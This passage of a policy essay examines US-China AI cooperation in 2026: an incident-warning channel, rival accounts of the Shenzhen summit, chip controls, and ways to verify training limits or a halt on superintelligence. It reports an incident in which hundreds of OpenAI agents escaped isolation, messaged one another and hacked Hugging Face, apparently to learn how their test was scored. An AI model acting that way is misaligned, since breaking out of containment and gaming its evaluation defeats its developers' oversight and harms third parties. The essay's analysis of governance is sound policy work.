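Bessent gave the fullest official description of the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries would use it to alert each other to serious incidents, and that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected officials to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command".

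EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that Bessent wanted each side to be able to promptly warn of incidents involving its own models. This suggests that the country whose model has gone wrong should send the alert, rather than the one that notices the damage.

Much less is known about when a government would have to use the channel. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. The White House's definition of "SI" doesn't narrow this down, because it is as broad as "AI". Reporting everything that fits the definition would bury the important warnings, but if officials reported only catastrophes, the warnings might come too late.

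The public statements also don't say who will staff the channel or what either side must do after an alert. A channel is useless if nobody answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the American defense secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. If the AI channel ran through the offices of the Treasury secretary and He Lifeng, it would help that the two men know each other. But the trade officials would have to find engineers, possibly in the middle of the night, to deal with an agent that was breaking into computers.

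The United States and China have so far published only that there will be a channel, without specifying what would trigger a warning, who would have to give it or what they would have to do next. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union specified all three, which makes it a more useful comparison than the Cold War "red telephone" that journalists have cited. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The country that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make it harmless.

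### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR later found that about 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. The channel did not exist yet, and even if it had, several people would have had to make difficult decisions before a warning reached Beijing.

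The channel connects governments, not companies, so OpenAI would have had to tell Washington. An American official would then have had to decide whether the incident was serious. Most people would say it was, because hundreds of agents had acted against their developer's wishes and broken into another company's computers. But Hugging Face and Modal Labs, which the agents hacked, are both American companies, so the incident would not qualify if "serious" means harmful to the other country.

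China did have something at stake, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face, and Chinese engineers download software from it. Agents with enough access might have replaced some of those files with sabotaged ones. A good definition of a serious incident would cover both actual cross-border harm and cases where harm could easily have crossed a border.

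A warning would have been most useful while the agents were still active, but the Americans would have known least then. They might have been able to say only that a company had lost control of some agents, that the US government had not ordered an attack, and which internet addresses the agents were using. Chinese companies could have blocked those addresses within minutes. METR published its much more detailed account in August, and Beijing could read it without any channel.

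A fuller warning that explained how the agents got in could have helped Chinese hackers do the same before anyone fixed the flaws. It would also have revealed to Beijing that OpenAI had a more capable model than any it had released. An official who thinks the greatest danger in AI is China getting ahead would probably want to leave out both details.

Chinese officials would then have had to decide whether to believe the warning. A government that had ordered a cyberattack would also want its victim to think it was an accident. The American explanation would have been easy to believe because the victims were American, but much harder to believe if the agents had broken into a Chinese power company.

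The published descriptions include nothing that would have given Beijing a say in what happened next, and OpenAI decided for itself how to respond. Chinese officials could have learned about the danger sooner, but they would not have been able to ask whether it was over.

The channel looks more valuable in the case that worries Xiao Qian, where one government mistakes the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack. A prompt warning might prevent retaliation, even if neither country had to do anything further. So the channel could reduce the risk that an AI accident starts a conflict, but it does very little to make such accidents less likely.

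### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The three accounts of what they agreed about AI have surprisingly little in common.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump, in an interview with NBC, described a strong shared interest in superintelligence and an agreement that there should be at least minimum guardrails. He said the leaders hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. This was a change of tone from September, when he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. But without a definition, nobody could tell whether either country was keeping to the guardrails, or whether the guardrails went beyond the existing dialogue and channel.

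China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view, not as something Trump had accepted. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, but it reports no agreement on guardrails.

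The third account comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November, after returning to Washington, that the presidents had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he considered this one of the main achievements of the trip.

If Bessent is right, the presidents extended the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to other military decisions. Sun Chenghao had proposed such an extension, but it would need a careful definition, as Bessent's wording shows. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A single drone that chooses its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

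"Involved" is vague too. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on an AI-generated list is involved in the decision but may have little influence on it. A government could honestly claim to be keeping the agreement while its officers approved nearly everything the AI suggested.

Bessent's account may be correct even though the Chinese text doesn't mention the promise he described. Governments often leave things out of such texts, and Xi's remark about human control could apply to armies. But both governments put their 2024 promise about nuclear weapons in writing, while only one side has described this one, in a television interview. That makes it easy for the other side to back out.

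It is also unclear whether the two governments have begun the new talks. On 17 November EconoTimes still described them as due. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' own meeting, in which case the governments kept to their timetable. But comparing ways to test advanced models would require specialists and more time than a one-hour meeting that also covered tariffs, Taiwan and Iran. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

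### Rivalry in the same weeks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power they could not buy. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could still buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-best type, the H200. He said Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s while China developed its own chips.

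A month earlier, on 16 October, China's commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover deploying a restricted model abroad, though foreigners could still use one through a website or an app. Technology that was already public would be exempt, and companies that publish their models would get simpler licensing. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

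These measures don't make the incident channel insincere. Bessent himself said that keeping humans involved in military operations had nothing to do with competition.

The chip rules make a larger agreement harder. They are the only measure in this period meant to slow progress towards more powerful AI, and they slow only China, which gives Beijing another reason to distrust American proposals for limits. Bessent encouraged this distrust by arguing in the same interview that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

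Both governments are using export controls to acquire the legal means to hold back a model, although they are doing it mainly to compete. China's draft controls would let Beijing stop a Chinese company from deploying a dangerous model abroad, and in June Washington used an export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5.

Trump seems unlikely to use them to keep a promise to Beijing. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, he also opposed strong regulation that would control or suppress SI and said he would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance. The two statements are consistent if the guardrails consist of warnings, shared testing methods and human involvement in war. But his opposition to strong regulation is hard to reconcile with any guardrail that would stop an American company from training or releasing a model.

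### Why they agreed

The trade talks explain much of the timing of these agreements. AI came up at summits that were mainly about tariffs, farm goods and rare earths, and the same two economic officials prepared the whole agenda. Leaders at such meetings need something to announce. Ng quotes George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, who thought that both sides might want to start with something relatively easy "to show more results". Chen meant farm trade and regarded AI as contentious, but an incident channel that imposes no duties is at least as easy to agree on as a soybean deal. In Shenzhen the Americans had no trade deal to announce, which may be one reason Bessent emphasized the military promise so heavily.

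The two countries' tariff truce lasts until 10 January 2027. If they let it lapse and their officials still answer the incident channel, it will have become more than a by-product of trade diplomacy.

Worries about hacking and accidents explain better than trade does why the two governments chose to warn each other about incidents rather than, say, announce joint research on cancer. Bessent proposed the warning channel two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and by November he was complaining that people were using Chinese models in cyberattacks. The break-in can't have been the original reason for the talks, because Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue in May, but it may well have influenced what the talks covered. The channel is also much better suited to accidents like the break-in than to deliberate attacks, since a government that had ordered an attack would be very unlikely to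 warn its victim.

The evidence that fear of superintelligence motivated either government is weaker. The best evidence is Xi's insistence, repeated in Washington and Shenzhen, that AI must always remain under human control. But worries about military drones or chatbots that ignore the censors could also explain this, and Chinese officials were using similar language years before the current talks. On the American side, Bessent's plan to compare tests of advanced models could help detect an AI escaping control, though he did not give that as the reason.

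Two governments that feared superintelligence would have particular reason to discuss AI that trains its own successors. Neither the September texts nor the accounts of Shenzhen mention such AI, though officials may have raised it in private. Everything the two governments have announced would also make sense if both saw AI as a powerful, accident-prone technology that would never surpass the people who built it.

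## What rivals can agree and check while both keep building

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) bases a policy on the idea that states follow their own interests, whatever their companies' ambitions. He thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, and that the most important decisions will happen inside each country. Washington and Beijing will both keep building powerful AI, and each will make it safer because it considers safety essential to its own security.

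Sheehan calls this "AI safety in parallel", and it still leaves work for diplomats. The two countries could learn from each other. American researchers have more experience of testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, while Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system in which companies register and test their models. Talks would also show each side what precautions the other is taking. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume it takes none, which gives them a reason to hurry.

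Rivals can do all of this without trusting each other. If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes loss of control seriously, an American can ask how Chinese laboratories test for it. Someone who has worked on the problem will usually give a better answer than someone who hasn't. The answer is some evidence of what Beijing understands, though it doesn't show that Beijing will act.

Sheehan opposes letting China trade safety work for chips, because he doubts that a government would do the work well as a half-hearted concession. His position may rule out the only deal that some Chinese officials want. At the 2024 Geneva talks, they refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls, according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026).

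### Where self-interest runs out

A government has good reasons of its own to stop a model from helping terrorists make a virus, and it can do so without a treaty. But it can't protect its citizens from another country's accident by acting alone. Suppose American and Chinese AI projects each have an independent 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The total risk is 19%. If the United States makes its own projects perfectly safe, the risk falls to 10%, and nothing more it does to those projects will reduce it.

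Governments are also more likely to adopt a precaution out of self-interest when it sets them back little. Sheehan thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to use a technique that, for example, made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. A technique that made a model 25% safer but delayed it by a year would be much harder to adopt alone. Two governments in an assurance game might both accept the delay if each were confident that the other would. Safety in parallel provides only part of that confidence, because each government learns what the other is doing now but not what it will do next year.

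Sheehan accepts that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops.

### Five possible agreements

The two governments could promise each other more than this. The table starts with the agreement that would interfere least with building superintelligence.

| Agreement | What each side promises | What cheating would look like | What the other side could see |
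|---|---|---|---|
| Similar rules, adopted separately | To regulate its own companies in its own way | Rules that nobody enforces | The published rules, and how companies behave in public |
| Common tests, private results | To run the same safety tests | Skipping a test or ignoring a bad result | Little, except by testing models that the rival has released |
| Shared results | To report what the tests find | Leaving out the worst results or the best model | The reports, and any mismatch with released models |
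| Checked limits on training | To use no more than a set amount of computing | Training at a hidden site, or disguising it as other work | Large data centres, and chips that inspectors can reach |
| A halt to superintelligence | To stop making general AI more capable | Secret training or secret research | Large data centres and declared chips, but very little of the research |

The United States and China can adopt similar rules without negotiating. Karson Elmgren, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Economist that if officials in both countries read the same technical papers, "they may both take reasonable actions in response". Some Chinese laboratories, including Baidu's, have adopted open-source code from Anthropic's developers that governs how AI agents communicate. Cheating on an arrangement like this is hard because each country can change its own rules whenever it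 likes.

### Tests and their results

The two countries might agree on common tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Each would test its own models and keep the results to itself, but officials in both countries would at least mean the same thing when they called a model dangerous.

The two countries might want to keep the results private because, as Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University points out in The Economist, data used to monitor AI safety is hard to separate from information that matters for developing AI. For example, a thousand difficult hacking problems with worked solutions would make a good test of whether a model is dangerous, but also good training material for a hacking model. A rival could also learn what to copy from a detailed record of a model's successes and failures. Keeping the results private would protect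 that record, but both countries would still have the hacking problems.

The United States could check on China more easily than the reverse, because American testers can download many of the best Chinese models and run the tests themselves. Chinese testers could study the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic only from outside. Neither country could test the other's unreleased models, which may be the most dangerous.

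Shared results would cover unreleased models too, if the reports were honest. But a company could leave out its worst results or submit its second-best model. The Economist expects governments would need intrusive checks to prevent this, such as inspections, or an international umpire that received information about data centres' activity. Some people in China already suspect that sharing safety data is a ruse to take Chinese technical secrets.

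Even honestly reported results don't oblige anyone to act on them. A government could report that a company's newest model had evaded its testers and still let the company keep training it.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a full treaty for governments that want to go much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries join. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the two countries alone would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

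The draft limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, a company can use to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A new model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that existed before the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and may monitor it |
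| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

Companies had already passed the main limit when MIRI proposed it. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. The proposal would let people keep using those models but not train them much further.

To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The draft counts them in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it somewhere inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners would keep their chips. Each country would update its list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory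 to the data centre, which is feasible because only a few companies make advanced ones.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because of how long cheating would take. Running at half their top speed, these chips would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips. By one estimate, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a job that now takes 10,000 chips would take about 120 in four years. The restrictions cover research on more efficient training, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Work on medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue.

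The United States and China would form an executive council, and each could veto its decisions. Neither would be likely to sign without a veto, but the veto weakens the inspections. If Washington suspected a secret site in China, it would ask the council for a surprise inspection, and Beijing could veto it. That would look suspicious, but Washington still wouldn't know what was inside. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse such an inspection, though Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no country has ever demanded one.

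Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for this treaty, and they sketch six stages that could lead up to it and beyond it:

1. The two presidents promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Research on verification begins.
2. Officials set up secure channels, tell each other in confidence about their most powerful systems every year, and give notice of large training runs.
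3. The two countries negotiate limits and try out ways of checking how people use chips.
4. The treaty comes into force.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment and on problems such as the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The existing incident channel is a modest version of the secure channels in this plan, but the two governments have not announced any promise about AI cyberattacks.

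### Where a chip is

Inspectors can visit a data centre and read the serial numbers on its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as established and highly effective, but expensive and intrusive. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China and leaving dummies with false serial-number stickers in their place. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The dummies were not working servers, so inspectors could have detected them by trying to switch them on.

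A trusted server can also help to verify where a chip is. The server sends a message that only that chip can answer, because the answer depends on a secret key inside it, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is close. In ordinary optical fibre, a reply within two milliseconds puts the chip at most about 200 kilometres away. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. The servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is very little for the chip industry. But smugglers might take over one of the trusted servers, and a chip sitting unused in a warehouse can't reply.

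Beijing may not like location checks on chips, because Washington wants them for enforcing export controls. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses them as a way to fight large-scale smuggling. A bill that would require them on exported chips passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. A treaty could use the same technology to check both countries, but the checks would need servers that both trusted.

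### Hidden data centres

Serial numbers and timed replies help only with chips that inspectors already know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a secret data centre would have to be to escape detection. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, and at least 10,000 data centres worldwide use as much power as those hundred chips.

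How much this matters depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that set one. MIRI's ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, but two of the others start at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The table shows how long a secret site would take to reach each limit, if its chips ran as fast as MIRI assumed.

| Size of site | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
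|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 H100s | Usually visible to satellites, unless someone disguises it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Hard to tell from an ordinary building | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 H100s | Fits in a container | 4 months | 320 years |

The higher limit would be much easier to check. A country would need about 32,000 H100s to break it within a year, and would have to hide them well, whereas it could break the lower limit in under two weeks at a site that satellites can't recognise. But the higher limit would also allow much more capable models, and nobody knows how much training would make a model too dangerous.

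A determined government might hide more than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

Nuclear inspectors made a similar mistake in the 1980s. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting facilities one by one, which helps explain why it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, as Avellar and Grunewald recount. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat. Good inspections could make that difficult at declared sites, but would do little about undiscovered ones.

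### What a chip is doing

Inspectors also have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), and the same chips can do both. Training currently requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so connecting them with slow cables would make large-scale training impractical while still allowing inference.

Inspectors could already do much of the checking in person if governments would accept it. Koopmanschap and Barten think constant access, tamper-proof cameras and various measurements would be enough at a declared site, because inspectors who were still unsure could have the power cut. But constant access would let foreign inspectors learn a great deal about a company's work.

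Researchers are looking for methods that reveal less. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) studies how to recognise a chip's work from physical signals. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) focuses on the electric current that chips draw, and cites recordings in which researchers hid training inside work they had declared as inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world. Similarly, the American–Soviet missile treaty of 1987 let inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray large vehicles leaving a former missile factory without entering the factory.

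| Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting chips in person | Works, but is expensive and intrusive |
| Searching for large data centres by satellite | Works above about 10 megawatts, unless someone disguises the site |
| Switching chips off under supervision | Works, but nobody can use the chips |
| Timing a chip's replies | Prototype, with an Nvidia version on the way |
| Recognising training from electric current or network traffic | Research |
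| Repeating a declared training run to see if the result matches | Research |
| Secure monitoring inside the chip | Research, which MIRI in 2025 expected to take two to five years |

Shih, Song and colleagues, who include Ding and several Chinese scholars, think verification could let the US and China cooperate on more cross-border risks (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

### What researchers are doing

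A ban on research would be the hardest part of a halt to check. Scher lists 28 methods that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and AI programs that look for forbidden work in a company's code, but some are not ready. About half of the algorithmic advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

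A ban could still slow progress considerably. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, which are easier to detect. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, and the threat of prison would probably deter most of them. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

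AI that does research makes these estimates less reassuring. Inspectors can interview scientists, but a secret project could run thousands of copies of an AI model without recruiting anybody. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By June 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. Under a treaty that began now, inspectors would have to monitor what AI models were working on as well as how companies trained them, and it is unclear how hard that would be.

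### How much ambition each agreement costs

Two countries can adopt similar rules, agree on tests and share results while both keep trying to build superintelligence. Their shared ambition may help, because a company that expects its next model to be hard to control has much more use for a rival's test of whether models evade their developers than a company that only wants to sell translation software.

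However, because of the problem Ding describes, a country that shares its best tests under such an agreement may help its rival build faster. That worries the leader more than the follower, but the follower has worries too. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a country that has better technology. The "unequal treaties" China signed in the 19th century have made its officials wary of any deal that might keep it in second place.

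A limit on training doesn't have to constrain a country immediately. If the limit were ten times higher than any planned training run, both countries could sign, get used to inspections and carry on building. The conflict would come later, when a company wanted to exceed the limit and its government had to choose between the agreement and its AI ambitions. Under MIRI's limit, both governments would face that choice as soon as the agreement took effect.

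China's government might find the choice easier than America's, because it has never made superintelligence a national goal. But it would also have to let American inspectors into important data centres. The draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities. That would make it easier for both governments to sign, but a military data centre would be a good place to hide forbidden training.

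MIRI's treaty formally only suspends the pursuit of superintelligence, since its final stage is to build it safely, but the wait could last decades. A country that wanted to resume sooner would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. A government that signed would therefore be giving up its best chance of building superintelligence alone.

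Neither country has to stop building to prepare for a treaty like this. They could each count their own chips, attack each other's prototype monitoring devices to find flaws, and let inspectors practise at one data centre in each country. Leaving this work until both governments were frightened enough to want a halt would be risky. Ding thinks real momentum usually comes only after a tragic accident, as it did after the chemical disaster at Bhopal in 1984 and the meltdown at Chernobyl in 1986. If an AI accident had the same effect, the two governments might want to check each other's chips within weeks, but secure monitoring inside the chips could still be years away.
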